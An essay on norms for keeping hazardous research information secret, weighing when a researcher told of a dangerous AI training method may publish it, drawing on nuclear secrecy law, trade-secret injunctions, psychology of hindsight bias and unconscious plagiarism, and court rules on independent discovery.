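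The reason for the exception was that Alice should be no worse off for having told Bob. If she had said nothing, he would have heard from Erin and published in March. He can therefore publish in March, which Erin has agreed to, without giving Alice a reason to regret telling him. This applies only if Erin would have told him anyway. If Erin spoke freely because he already knew, or if she first heard about the method from Alice, Bob should follow Alice's terms.

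### Does it matter how Bob learned it?

If Bob publishes a dangerous method, readers can misuse it just as easily whether he heard about it from Alice or worked it out himself. So it may seem odd that he has to keep it secret only if Alice told him about it.

The exception protects Bob from losing his own work because he listened to someone. If he obeyed a rule without the exception, telling him about the method would reduce the chance that he shares it from 3% to zero. But Alice could then stop every group working along the same lines from publishing its own research by describing her method to them. Bob would have good reason to avoid talking to her, and the rule is supposed to make such conversations easier.

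The exception is based more on what people can safely say to each other than on how dangerous the information is. That is a good defense of the exception when the danger is moderate or uncertain. It is weaker if the method could help someone kill millions of people, because removing a 3% chance of release would then be well worth a few awkward conversations.

But the exception only removes Alice's veto, and Bob could still be wrong to publish. Ruthenis blurs this when he writes that someone who qualifies "should feel free to talk about" the hazard. His argument shows only that Alice's opinion no longer decides the matter. Bob still has to decide whether publishing would do more harm than good, and Alice's worry is still evidence that it would. Bob's own discovery is some evidence that it wouldn't, because it suggests that other people will find the method soon and that his silence may delay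 its spread less.

Some physicists who studied nuclear fission before the United States entered the Second World War practiced this kind of restraint. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes how Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, began trying in February 1939 to persuade colleagues in America, Britain and France to withhold their results, for fear that Nazi Germany would use them to build a bomb. The findings were the scientists' own, so they didn't need anyone else's permission to share them. The first attempts failed, partly because it was difficult to communicate with the leading French researcher, Frédéric Joliot, and partly because the Americans disagreed among themselves. But in 1940, several scientists withheld important papers.

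One of those papers showed that graphite would work very well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons down in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist thinks their programme might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American result. The Americans could easily have made the mistake of assuming that competent physicists in Germany would find the same thing anyway.

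### A law without the exception

The American physicists were free to publish. Since 1946, American law has removed that freedom for much information about nuclear weapons, including information that people discover themselves. The legal term for this information is Restricted Data. The current definition, from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and some data on nuclear materials and energy, unless the government has released it.

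Quist explains that such data is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone produces it. A private person may legally work it out but may not pass it to anyone who lacks authorisation. In principle the law could even forbid him to keep his own results, because he has no security clearance. *Communication of Restricted Data*, the section of the law that makes disclosure a crime, applies to people who have the data "lawfully or unlawfully", but only if they intend to injure the United States or help a foreign country, or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The maximum sentence is life in prison for someone who intends this and ten years for someone who only has reason to believe it. A warning like Alice's might therefore matter even to a person who found the information himself, because it could give him that reason to believe.

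The government tested this law against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article piecing together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished the article in February 1979, and the magazine sent a copy to the Department of Energy to check its technical accuracy. Officials replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts so that the rest could appear. The magazine decided to publish anyway, and the government sued. In *‘Born Classified’*, a column in the *New York Law Journal*, Goodale (1979) pointed out that the government's theory didn't require it to show that anyone had leaked the information or taken it from the government.

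The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same facts in public sources. The government replied that some of them had never appeared in public, and that even public facts can become dangerous when someone combines them. Warren agreed with the government and issued a preliminary injunction, which barred publication until the court could decide the whole case. He found ideas in the article that he couldn't find in the public literature. He also thought that collecting the right facts took skill. The physicist G. I. Taylor had once calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, but most people who saw it could not have done that.

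Warren doubted that anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, because building one takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid some dead ends and build one sooner. He answered the argument that other countries would have the bomb eventually by saying that "time itself may be very important". The same answer applies to Bob's claim that he would have found Alice's method eventually.

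Morland would qualify for Ruthenis's exception if, as the magazine maintained, he had worked only from public sources, because no one would then have told him the secret in confidence. But Warren based his decision on what foreign weapons designers would learn from the article that they couldn't easily have learned without it. Bob has to consider the same thing about his own readers once he is free of Alice's veto.

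In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the order, arguing that the secret was already out. Newspapers and magazines had discussed the design, and two secret government reports had been on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos for several years because officials had declassified them by mistake. Both sides accepted that one of the reports revealed all three key ideas. In his second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren still refused. He found the press accounts speculative and incomplete, and he held that a mistaken release didn't put the reports in the public domain, although he couldn't tell whether foreign agents had read them. On that reasoning, a visitor who had read the reports in the library apparently wouldn't have been free to repeat what he had learned.

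The order stopped the magazine only temporarily, and other people could still find and print the same information. Quist records that others did publish essentially the same information and the government dropped the case, so the courts never gave a final judgment. The article had been due in April and appeared in the November issue, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher.

Quist says this was the only time the government had gone to court against a private party who refused to keep Restricted Data secret. Others had complied, including *Scientific American*, which in 1950 cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe at the government's request and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. Nearly thirty years later, Bethe gave evidence for the government against *The Progressive*.

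Under current US regulations, officials deciding whether to classify new nuclear information must consider whether it is so widely known, or so obvious to experts, that classifying it would make the classification system less credible. They can't classify information if they have significant doubt about the need, or to prevent embarrassment or restrict competition. If a private person produced the information, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it, in writing, and the department must then announce publicly that it has done so. The first such decision, in 2001, concerned a way of separating isotopes with lasers.

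Alice doesn't have to meet any of these conditions, and Bob has no one to appeal to if she is being foolish. That makes it much harder to justify extending her veto to things he found out for himself.

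## Waiting as long as independent discovery would have taken

Suppose Bob has planned an experiment for Monday that would reveal Alice's training method. On Sunday she describes the method to him. He now knows how the experiment would come out, so he cancels it. Under Ruthenis's exception, he has to stay silent indefinitely because he knows the method only from her. If she had told him on Tuesday, he would already have found it himself and could have published it right away.

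Two days shouldn't make that much difference, and the gap gives Bob a reason to avoid Alice until he has finished his experiments.

Leake thinks nearly every idea about AI may be dangerous to publish, but she suggested softening the exception. In a comment under *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, she imagined someone telling her of a hazard that she was confident she would have discovered a week later. That person, she wrote, should "only get to dictate me not-sharing-it for a week." She reasoned that knowing something is a matter of degree. Anyone could perhaps work out anything given enough time, so what matters is how much time the teller saved them.

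The restatement with *X* and *t* puts the same idea more formally. Under it, Bob must stay silent until he would have known the information anyway. Its writer offered it as a clear statement of Ruthenis's own policy. The comment opens with "mea culpa", so its writer was probably the critic who had misread whose worries the policy protects.

The formal version is slightly broader than Leake's. Leake asks when she would have discovered the hazard on her own, while the formal version also includes other ways of learning about it, such as reading a journal.

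Leake would apply her rule to reminders as well as new information. Suppose Bob read about a technique years ago and forgot it, and Alice now tells him it deserves another look. Ruthenis would let him discuss it at once because he already knew it, but Leake would have him wait as long as it would have taken him to think of it again without Alice. Her proposal therefore shortens the wait for people who hear something new but lengthens it for those who are reminded of something they knew.

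If Bob was going to reread the old paper in October for a course he teaches, he can wait until October to share the idea. Usually there is no such scheduled date. A researcher can roughly estimate how long an experiment will take, but it is much harder to guess when a forgotten idea would have come back to mind.

Leake presented this as a rule for an ideal world, and said it was unclear how fraught it would be to use in the real one. She didn't say what she expected to go wrong. One worry is that Bob has to estimate the date of independent discovery himself, and would like it to be soon. The rule is also incomplete, because even a perfect estimate can't honestly be reduced to a single date.

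### Why the rule needs a confidence level

Suppose Bob would have taken a year on average to find the method, and that luck plays a large part, so that he is as likely to find it in one week as in any other week when he is still looking. The time to discovery then follows an exponential distribution. If *m* is the average time, the chance that he would have found the method by time *t* is

1 − *e*^(−*t*/*m*).

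If he wants to be sure with probability *c* that he would have found it by the time he speaks, he has to wait for

*m* × ln(1 / (1 − *c*)).

If independent discovery takes one year on average, the wait is about 8 months for 50% confidence that it would have happened by then, and 28 months for 90%. The formal version doesn't specify which confidence level to use. Leake's version requires her to be "confident", which people could reasonably take to mean anything from 70% to 99%.

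The table shows Bob's error at each level, measured as the time between the date he would have found the method and the date the rule lets him publish. This assumes that he would have published as soon as he found it. Each average counts errors in the opposite direction as zero.

| Confidence | Wait | Average time too early | Average time too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.3 months | 6.0 months | 2.3 months |
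| 63% | 12.0 months | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |
| 90% | 27.6 months | 1.2 months | 16.8 months |
| 99% | 55.3 months | 0.1 months | 43.4 months |

If Bob waits only until there is a 50% chance that he would have discovered the method himself, it comes out almost four months sooner on average than if Alice had never told him. He is as likely to speak too late as too early, but some discoveries would have taken him several years, and in those cases he speaks far too early. To leave the average date unchanged, he has to wait the full year, when the chance reaches 63%.

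The right level depends on how bad it is to speak too early compared with too late. Suppose each day too early does *k* times as much harm as each day too late. If Bob waits one more day, he has a probability of 1 − *c* of avoiding a day too early and a probability of *c* of adding a useless day of silence. He should keep waiting until the expected harms are equal, which happens when *c* = *k* / (*k* + 1). So the right level is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and 90% if a day too early is nine times as bad.

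Alice and Bob disagree about *k*. Bob thinks the method is harmless, so he would set *k* at zero and publish today. Alice might set it at 99 and ask for more than four and a half years. The deference rule was meant to prevent this argument, but under the graded rule they will have it anyway unless they settle the confidence level some other way. Bob could let Alice choose the level, just as the original rule lets her make the whole decision, but she could then make the wait as long as she liked. At 99.9% it is almost seven years. It would be better for researchers to agree on a level before anyone knows whether they will be telling someone about the next hazard or being told about it.

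They would also need to be careful about how they state their estimates. Leake, in *All of Tamsin Leake's Comments + Replies*, complains that people who hear that powerful AI will "probably" arrive within some number of years take this to mean it will arrive in about that many years. Her example is a half-life of ten years, which means an even chance of arrival within ten years but also a real chance in the first year. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that a half-life is shorter than the corresponding average.

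Bob can cause the same confusion by telling Alice that he would have found her method "within a year". Under a 90% rule, he has to wait 12 months if he means that he is 90% sure of it, 28 months if he means that it would have taken a year on average, and 40 months if he means that he had an even chance of finding it within a year.

The confidence level matters less when discovery depends on a schedule. Suppose Bob has an experiment under way that is certain to reveal the method and is equally likely to finish at any time between 11 and 13 months from now. The chance that he would have found the method by then reaches 50% after 12 months and 90% less than a month later. The confidence level matters more when he might never have found the method. Suppose there is a 60% chance that he would ever have found it, and that it would then have taken a year on average, depending on luck in the same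 way as before. The chance reaches 50% after about 21 months but never reaches 90%, so at that level he must stay silent under the graded rule until he would have learned the method some other way.

Bob could avoid choosing a level by drawing his date at random from the same distribution. The method would then be exactly as likely to come out in any given month as if Alice had said nothing, which is what Ruthenis wanted from the exception. However, Bob would have an 8% chance of being free to publish within the first month. Even if Alice accepted the mathematics, she might find it hard to confide in someone who would then choose his date at random.

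### Whose discovery matters?

So far we have considered only when Bob would have learned the information on his own. The harm from sharing it depends more on when the public would have learned it, and on when someone dangerous would have.

Suppose Bob is one of the best researchers in the field and would have found Alice's method in a month. If he never spoke, it would appear in print in two years, and a careless company would then use it to train a much more powerful system. Under the graded rule, Bob waits a month and publishes, so the company gets the method 23 months sooner than if he had kept quiet.

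Alice also tells Frank, who works on something else and would only have learned the method when it appeared in print, so he has to wait two years before sharing it. But suppose a second careless company has already found the method and is using it in secret. Frank's silence can't keep the method from that company, and it delays other researchers from noticing that training has become cheaper and preparing for the results.

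So Bob waits a month even though his article would do a lot of damage, and Frank waits two years even though his silence has no effect on the second company. The rule only ensures that Alice loses nothing by telling them. The 23 months still matter to everyone the company puts at risk, and Bob has to take them into account when he decides whether to publish after his month is over.

Frank probably won't have to wait two years, because he would have read Bob's article even if Alice had never spoken to either of them. So when Alice tells several people, she can count on them all staying silent only until the shortest of their waits ends. The researchers best able to check whether her method is dangerous would often have found it soonest on their own, so they will often have the shortest waits.

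Mistakes make this worse. If each of ten recipients has a one-in-five chance of badly underestimating how long he would have taken, and their errors are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them does. The recipient with the shortest estimate then decides for everyone, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse.

A dangerous person may also discover the information later than it becomes public. For example, a method may appear in the proceedings of a small workshop without being noticed by a company that would use it. By then Bob would have known the method, as would anyone else who looked, but a popular article by him could still bring it to the company's attention.

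A rule could instead make Bob wait until the dangerous company would have known the method. That would track the harm more closely, but Bob has little idea who the dangerous people are or what they know, and the wait could easily last decades. The rule would also have nothing to do with Alice, since a stranger who discovered the method unaided would have to wait just as long.

In software security, where people have measured how often others rediscover a flaw, many researchers set a fixed deadline for publication instead of estimating when someone else would have found the flaw.

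### How courts measure a head start

Judges in trade-secret cases have to estimate such dates. A trade secret is information that is valuable to a business because its competitors don't know it, and that the business takes reasonable steps to protect. The owner can sue someone who steals the secret or misuses it after learning it in confidence, but not a competitor who develops the same thing independently, so the law has an exception much like Ruthenis's.

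If someone misuses a secret, a court can issue an injunction forbidding them to use it, and must decide how long the injunction should last. Under Section 2 of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that most American states have adopted in some form, the injunction ends when the information is no longer secret, but a court may extend it for a reasonable period to remove any commercial advantage that the misuse would otherwise bring. English lawyers call this advantage a springboard, and English courts have limited injunctions to the time the advantage is likely to last.

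*Winston Research Corp. v. Minnesota Mining & Manufacturing Co.* (1965), an American appeals case, shows how a court can set the length of a waiting period. A division of the company now called 3M was developing a tape recorder with unusually accurate timing. In 1962 the head of the project left and helped to found Winston Research, which hired many of its technicians from the same project. Winston built a machine of similar accuracy in about fourteen months.

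The trial judge barred Winston from using 3M's secrets for two years from the judgment. The appeals court upheld the two-year ban, although 3M wanted a permanent one and Winston wanted none. It accepted that the secrets would soon be public because 3M was demonstrating and selling its own machine. It treated two years as roughly the time an honest competitor would need to build a successful machine once the secrets were public.

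The fourteen months Winston took couldn't show how long independent discovery would have required, because its staff had brought the secrets with them. Likewise, once Alice has told Bob the method, nothing he does afterwards can show how long he would have needed without her. The court could instead consider a typical honest competitor, and Alice and Bob could ask how long a competent researcher with Bob's equipment and background would take. The answer will differ from the time Bob would have needed, but other people can debate it using evidence, and it doesn't depend on Bob's opinion of his own ability.

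The court was also stricter than Leake. It thought 3M was entitled to protection for as long as its secrets stayed secret, and it added the competitor's development time to the date when the secrets would become public. Leake would let Bob speak as soon as he would have found the method himself, even if nobody else had heard of it.

A mistake about the date is less serious for a commercial secret than for a hazard. If a judge ends an injunction a year too soon, 3M loses some sales, and money can make up for at least part of the loss. But if Bob publishes a year too soon, the people who suffer may be strangers who never knew he was waiting, and no payment can make the method secret again.

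A competitor who independently develops a trade secret also has good reason to keep it secret, since it is worth more to him if his rivals don't have it. So the law can leave him free to do as he likes with it without much risk that it will spread. But Bob, as a researcher, gets credit for publishing, so the method may reach everyone at once when his wait ends.

Finally, judges limit these injunctions partly to encourage competition and to let employees use their skills in a new job. The public usually gains when a second company can make a good tape recorder. But Alice is afraid of a second company being able to use her method. If she is right about it, the usual reason for a short wait becomes a reason for a longer one.

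## Can people tell what they would have found on their own?

Bob can use the exception for independent discovery, or work out how long he must wait under the graded rule, only if he can tell what he would have known if Alice had told him nothing. He can't go back and find out, because she has already told him.

Even if he later reaches the method through weeks of honest work, Alice may have steered him to it, as Ruthenis warns in a footnote. This is contamination, in which hearing about something influences a later "discovery" of it, so the discovery isn't independent.

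A commenter on a different post, about people who misuse promises of secrecy, described the problem from Bob's side. To keep a secret properly, you have to act as if you didn't know it. But if Bob notices three facts that all point to Alice's method, he may not be able to tell whether they would have been enough for him to work it out. Perhaps they would only have made him 30% sure, and he would then have looked for more evidence. The commenter wondered whether Bob should carry out a pretend investigation, but doubted that it would mean anything. So by telling Bob, Alice has taken away his chance to find the method himself and discuss it freely. If he decides he would have found it anyway, the commenter expects her to disagree.

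Psychologists have studied two mistakes that Bob could make. He might remember that Alice told him but overestimate his chances of finding the method without her, or he might forget that she told him and think the idea was his.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes some of the first experiments on it. Students in Israel read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. Some also read a final sentence stating, often falsely, that one of the outcomes had happened. In one group, students who weren't told an outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Learning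 of an outcome raised its average probability in all 24 comparisons of this kind, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The next experiment is closer to Bob's situation. Fischhoff gave 80 students the same passages with an outcome attached and asked them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who hadn't been told it. The difference between 9.2 and 10.8 could easily be due to chance, so asking people to ignore the outcome may have had no effect.

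Knowing the outcome also affected which facts the students thought mattered. The students read that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Those who were told that the British had won gave this fact more weight than those who didn't know the outcome, and those trying to ignore the victory thought they would have seen the fact's importance anyway. If Bob rereads last year's notes after talking to Alice, the lines that point to her method will stand out, and he may not notice how many other lines pointed elsewhere.

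It doesn't help much to ask when a typical competent researcher would have found the method. When Fischhoff asked students to guess the answers of other students who hadn't known the outcome, those who knew it guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. Bob also can't rely on his memory of what he used to expect. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people in another study estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened.

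All of this makes Bob likely to speak too soon. In the 1975 experiments, learning of an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it, on average. If Bob really had an even chance of finding the method within a year, with luck playing a large part, and the graded rule requires 50% confidence, he should wait 12 months. But if hearing the method doubles the odds in his mind, he will think he had a two-in-three chance and wait less than eight months. The effect was stronger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand. If the same is true of research, Bob will misjudge his chances most for surprising methods, which he is least likely to have found.

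Later studies mostly support the bias but disagree about its size, although two meta-analyses found similar averages. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If ratings are normally distributed, the average person who knows an outcome gives it a higher likelihood rating than about 65% of people who don't know it. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small and which is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations.

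According to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to repeat the 1975 study, Chen and colleagues' 2021 repeat of the experiment on ignoring the outcome found an effect of 0.60 in a sample of 890. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tried it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. FORRT lists one other failure, from 2024, but it may be an earlier report of the Brazilian study, since both also looked at depressive symptoms.

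Warning Bob about the bias probably isn't enough. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it.

### Mistaking Alice's idea for his own

Unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia, happens when someone presents another person's idea as their own because they have forgotten where it came from. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy published the first experiments on it in 1989. As Government Executive's *The Biggest Reason We Steal Other People’s Ideas* (2015) describes them, people in groups of four took turns naming sports, musical instruments, clothes or four-legged animals, until each person had named four of each. They then tried to write down the items they had named, and afterwards to think of new ones.

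According to a summary by the psychologist Kellogg, quoted in The Marginalian (2014), 75% of participants included at least one item that wasn't theirs when they listed their own, and 70% repeated at least one old item when they tried to think of new ones. These figures make errors seem more common than they are, because each person had sixteen items to recall. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) puts the error rate at 3 to 9% of cases. If each item has an 8% chance of being wrong, about three-quarters of people will make at least one mistake in sixteen.

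Bob would probably also think about how to improve Alice's idea, which makes the mistake more likely. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, Perfect and Stark (2012) asked groups of students for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a brick. The students then took some of the ideas and wrote down three improvements to each. They pictured others in their minds and did nothing with the rest. A week later they tried to list the ideas they had originally contributed.

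| What the student had done with other people's ideas | Ideas wrongly claimed per student: uses for objects | Ideas wrongly claimed per student: student life |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Pictured them | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Improved them | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which students suggested ways to improve their course, their city and their university. In earlier work, Perfect and Stark found that improving an idea twice could lead to up to 13 times as many false claims, and that a longer delay made the effect stronger. Elliman (2009), in *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism*, describes an experiment that offered people money to avoid these mistakes, but 75% still claimed someone else's idea and nobody earned the reward.

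Elliman describes two other relevant experiments. In one, people heard suggestions for reducing traffic accidents and later tried to think of new ones. They repeated 13% of the suggestions they believed came from town planners, but only 8% of those they believed came from students. If Bob respects Alice's work, he may be more likely to mistake her idea for a new one of his own. In the other experiment, people who had translated or summarised an unfamiliar idea tended to claim that they had known it already. Ruthenis's exception also covers people who already knew the idea, so Bob could wrongly believe that he qualifies.

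But people also make the opposite mistake and credit their own ideas to others. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, pointed out that most experiments could detect only stolen ideas, because they asked people to recall only their own. They had pairs of people name items in several categories, then asked each person to list both their own items and their partner's. After a week, people claimed 22% of their partner's ideas as their own and credited 17% of their own to their partner. The difference between the two rates could be due to chance. So Bob might also credit Alice with something he thought of himself, and needlessly keep quiet about it. He can correct that mistake if he later finds an old note showing the idea was his, but he can't undo publishing her method if he later finds a note showing it was hers.

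### How much like research are these experiments?

Bob's situation is quite different from that of students naming animals, who have no notes to check and little reason to care who said "horse". Alice's method is a single unusual idea that came with a warning, so Bob will probably remember the conversation. He is more likely to forget where the idea came from if he spends months improving it or hears many others. If he has a 2% chance of forgetting the source of each of thirty ideas, and the mistakes are independent, there is a 45% chance that he makes at least one.

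The experiments on hindsight bias mostly involved events that people knew little about, while Bob is an expert. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that familiarity with the task affects the size of the bias. In one experiment a little closer to research, people read about the design of scientific studies, and those who learned the first result thought it more likely to recur than did those who had only imagined it. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a successful replication with 608 people and an effect size of 0.40.

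Even in that experiment, people weren't asked whether they would have thought of something themselves. Recognizing a right answer is usually easier than coming up with it, so the error could be larger in Bob's case, but that is a guess. The experiments also didn't test Ruthenis's worry about steering, because the participants didn't choose what to work on. The results give Bob good reason to distrust his feeling that he would have found the method, but he can't use them to work out how many months to add to his wait.

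### Making a record before Alice speaks

Bob needs evidence of what he knew before Alice shared her method. The easiest way to get it is for Alice to first name only the general subject and say, "I have something on the cost of training. What do you already know about it?" If Bob's answer includes her method, they both know he is free to discuss it. But he has to reveal his own ideas first, and some of them may be hazards too. Alice's question is also a small hint that there is something to find.

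Dated notes let him keep his ideas to himself. They should include his plans as well as his results, because the graded rule depends on what he was going to do. "Run the small-model test on Monday" is much better evidence than a general interest in cheaper training. He could also write down when he expects to finish, before he hears anything that might change his estimate. But Alice can't tell whether he wrote or edited the notes after their conversation.

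Scientists dealt with this problem long before computers. In 1676, Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a jumble of letters in alphabetical order, and two years later he revealed the Latin sentence they spelled. This let him keep the law from his rivals and later show that he had already known it in 1676.

The modern version is a cryptographic commitment, which uses a hash function. A common one, SHA-256, turns any text into a string of 64 characters. The same text always produces the same string, and changing even a comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string, or to find two texts that produce the same string.

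Before Alice describes her method, Bob writes down what he knows, adds a long random number, runs the whole text through a hash function and sends her the resulting string. She can't work out what he wrote from the string. If they later disagree, he shows her the text and the random number. She runs them through the same function, and if she gets the same string, he must have had that text before she spoke. He needs the random number because his note might be short and easy to guess, and without it anyone who saw the string could try likely notes until one matched.

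Bob needs to show his note only to Alice, who already knows the method, so he can prove his case without spreading the method further. But he could cheat by committing to fifty guesses and revealing only the one that was right. Alice should therefore ask for a single commitment covering everything he wants to claim. A commitment also doesn't prove that he thought of the method himself, since Erin might have told him. Nor can it prove that he would have found something he hadn't yet written down.

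### Leaving the work to people who haven't heard

Software companies sometimes avoid the question of what someone would have done without knowing a secret by giving the work to people who don't know it. In the 1980s, Phoenix Technologies wanted to sell a substitute for the BIOS, the program that starts an IBM personal computer, without copying IBM's code. One group of engineers studied IBM's program and wrote a description of what it did. A separate group, who hadn't seen the code, wrote a new program from that description. This is called clean-room work.

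Bob could do something similar if he has colleagues working on the same problem, by saying nothing to them about Alice's method and no longer directing the project. If they find the method, they have found it independently, and nobody has to estimate the date. He can't give them a description, as the Phoenix engineers did, because the description would be the hazard. He also has to avoid hints, such as suddenly asking for a larger budget for one experiment, which may make his colleagues wonder why.

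Clean-room work can also test what people would produce without the secret. In *NEC v. Intel* (1989), a dispute about the low-level instructions inside a processor, NEC hired an engineer who hadn't seen Intel's code to write his own version. Parts of his version resembled both companies' code, and the judge took this as evidence that technical constraints, not copying, explained much of the resemblance between NEC's code and Intel's.

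Alice and Bob shouldn't copy this test. If they ask a new team to work on training costs and the team finds the method, more people will know it, and under Ruthenis's exception all of them will be free to publish it. Clean-room work makes sense here only with people who were going to do the research anyway.

### Asking a third party

Alice and Bob could instead ask Grace, whom they both trust, to compare Alice's description of the method with Bob's notes from before the conversation and the history of his project. Grace would have less reason than either of them to prefer one answer. But one more person would then know the method, so she should agree to keep it secret before she sees anything.

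Grace will also have hindsight bias. If she reads Alice's description first, Bob's notes may seem to lead straight to the method. She should read his notes first and write down which experiments she thinks he would have done next and how long they would have taken. She should then read Alice's description and check whether those experiments would have revealed the method. If the notes contain several promising directions and she would have chosen a different one, that is evidence against Bob's claim.

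### How American courts handle the same question

Courts have to answer a similar question when the police break the law to get evidence. Prosecutors generally can't use such evidence against the person whose rights the police violated, but they can if the police also obtained it lawfully or would have done so anyway.

In *Murray v. United States* (1988), federal agents forced their way into a Boston warehouse without a warrant and saw bales of marijuana. They left, got a warrant without mentioning what they had seen, and came back to seize the bales. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors could use the marijuana if the second search was independent of the first. It wouldn't be independent if what the agents saw had prompted them to seek the warrant, or if the magistrate had relied on it in granting one. The lower court hadn't clearly decided whether the agents would have sought a warrant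 if they hadn't gone in first, so the justices sent the case back.

This is very close to Ruthenis's footnote. Bob has to show that he would have decided to run his later experiments without Alice, as well as that they were sound and didn't use anything she said. Otherwise he could rerun an experiment that he knows will work and claim the result as his own discovery. When police build a second trail of evidence to hide where the first came from, it's called parallel construction. Another commenter in the discussion of secrecy expected dishonest people to use the same trick.

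In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), a detective violated a murder suspect's right to a lawyer by persuading him to lead officers to a child's body. About 200 volunteers had already been searching for her, and stopped only when he agreed to help. According to testimony, they would have found the body in another three to five hours. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence because the police would inevitably have discovered it by lawful means.

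So *Murray* resembles Ruthenis's exception, which depends on where Bob's knowledge came from, and *Nix* resembles the graded rule, which depends on what he would have learned anyway. The prosecution has the burden of proof in both kinds of case. In *Nix* the Court required it to show that discovery was more likely than not, and said the inquiry should rest on verifiable historical facts. Justice Brennan wanted stronger proof, arguing in dissent that the question is hypothetical. In *Murray* the majority said officers' assurances about what they would have done don't settle the matter. Justice Marshall objected in dissent that such claims are easy to make and hard to disprove.

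A research norm could borrow most of this. Bob should have the burden of proof, because he has the records of his own work and wants to do something irreversible. The evidence should be about what he was already doing when Alice spoke. An experiment he had booked for Monday is like the search party in *Nix*, because someone else can check the booking and work out what the experiment would have revealed. His feeling that the method is obvious can't be checked in this way, so it is more like an officer's assurance. But the "more likely than not" standard, which is the 50% level under the graded rule, is too low if the method could do serious harm.

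Applying the courts' burden of proof to Bob without any limits would be unfair, because the police in those cases had broken the law and Bob has only listened to Alice. If he has to prove everything, she can block his research by describing her method before he can write anything down. Alice should therefore have to let him make a record before she describes her method. If she doesn't, she shouldn't hold gaps in his notes against him, and they should ask Grace to decide from any other evidence, such as his bookings, his computer logs and what his colleagues remember.

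## Who may release a hazard, and to whom

If Bob can't show that he would have found the training method without Alice, he needs someone's permission to discuss it. Under Ruthenis's rule, that person is Alice. But she may have heard about the method from someone else, be impossible to reach, or be a poor judge of the danger. The decision could instead go to everyone who knows the method, a coordinator they appoint, a panel of outsiders, or the government.

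### Owning information and being careful with it

People ask each other to keep information secret for two different reasons. One is ownership. If Alice tells Bob her social security number, she is in effect lending it to him, and he may use it only in ways she would approve of. If he is confident that she wouldn't mind, he may share it with Carol on the same terms. The number still belongs to Alice, so she may print it in a newspaper if she chooses.

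The other reason to keep an idea secret is caution. A physicist who works out how to build a nuclear reactor may have no wish to own the idea, and would normally be glad to teach it, but she keeps quiet because reactors are dangerous. Before she tells a colleague, she wants to know whether he would misuse the idea or repeat it to someone who would. That depends on his judgment about reactors in particular, so she might trust him with the idea even if she wouldn't trust him with gossip.

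Alice's permission to publish is enough if Bob was keeping quiet because the method is hers, but not if he was keeping quiet because it is dangerous. Suppose a company that wants to use the method offers her a job, and she then tells Bob to publish. In the second case, Bob should ask what changed her mind, because her new job hasn't made the method any safer. Now suppose Alice refuses, but someone who knows far more about the danger says yes. As the owner, she can refuse without a reason, but if she is refusing out of caution, she should want to hear what the expert knows.

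The physicist Leo Szilard tried to use ownership to contain a dangerous idea. He patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty in 1936 so that it would stay secret. This kept the patent secret, but it gave him no control over physicists who reached the same idea independently, as several did in 1939.

Ruthenis's rule lets Alice decide whether Bob may publish the hazard she told him about, because she might not have told him otherwise. That reason justifies only a veto. Bob has to stay silent if she refuses, but her consent removes only her own objection, and he still has to decide whether publishing is wise.

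### How many people should have to agree?

If the reason is caution, asking several people is natural. Suppose five people know about an idea, and each independently has a 20% chance of misjudging whether it is safe to release.

| Who can release it | Chance of releasing a real hazard | Chance of withholding a harmless idea |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 67.2% | 0.03% |
| Alice alone | 20.0% | 20.0% |
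| Any three together | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Any four together | 0.7% | 26.3% |
| Only all five together | 0.03% | 67.2% |

The top row shows the unilateralist's curse, and the bottom row shows the same problem in reverse. Alice does worse than a majority in both rows.

The best rule for a group of five depends on how much worse it is to release a hazard than to withhold a harmless idea. If real hazards and harmless ideas are equally common, a majority of three is best when releasing a hazard is 1 to 4 times as bad. Four people should have to agree when it is 4 to 64 times as bad, and all five when it is more than 64 times as bad. A method that could help someone cause a catastrophe could easily pass that last threshold, but one that only saves a rival some money is unlikely to.

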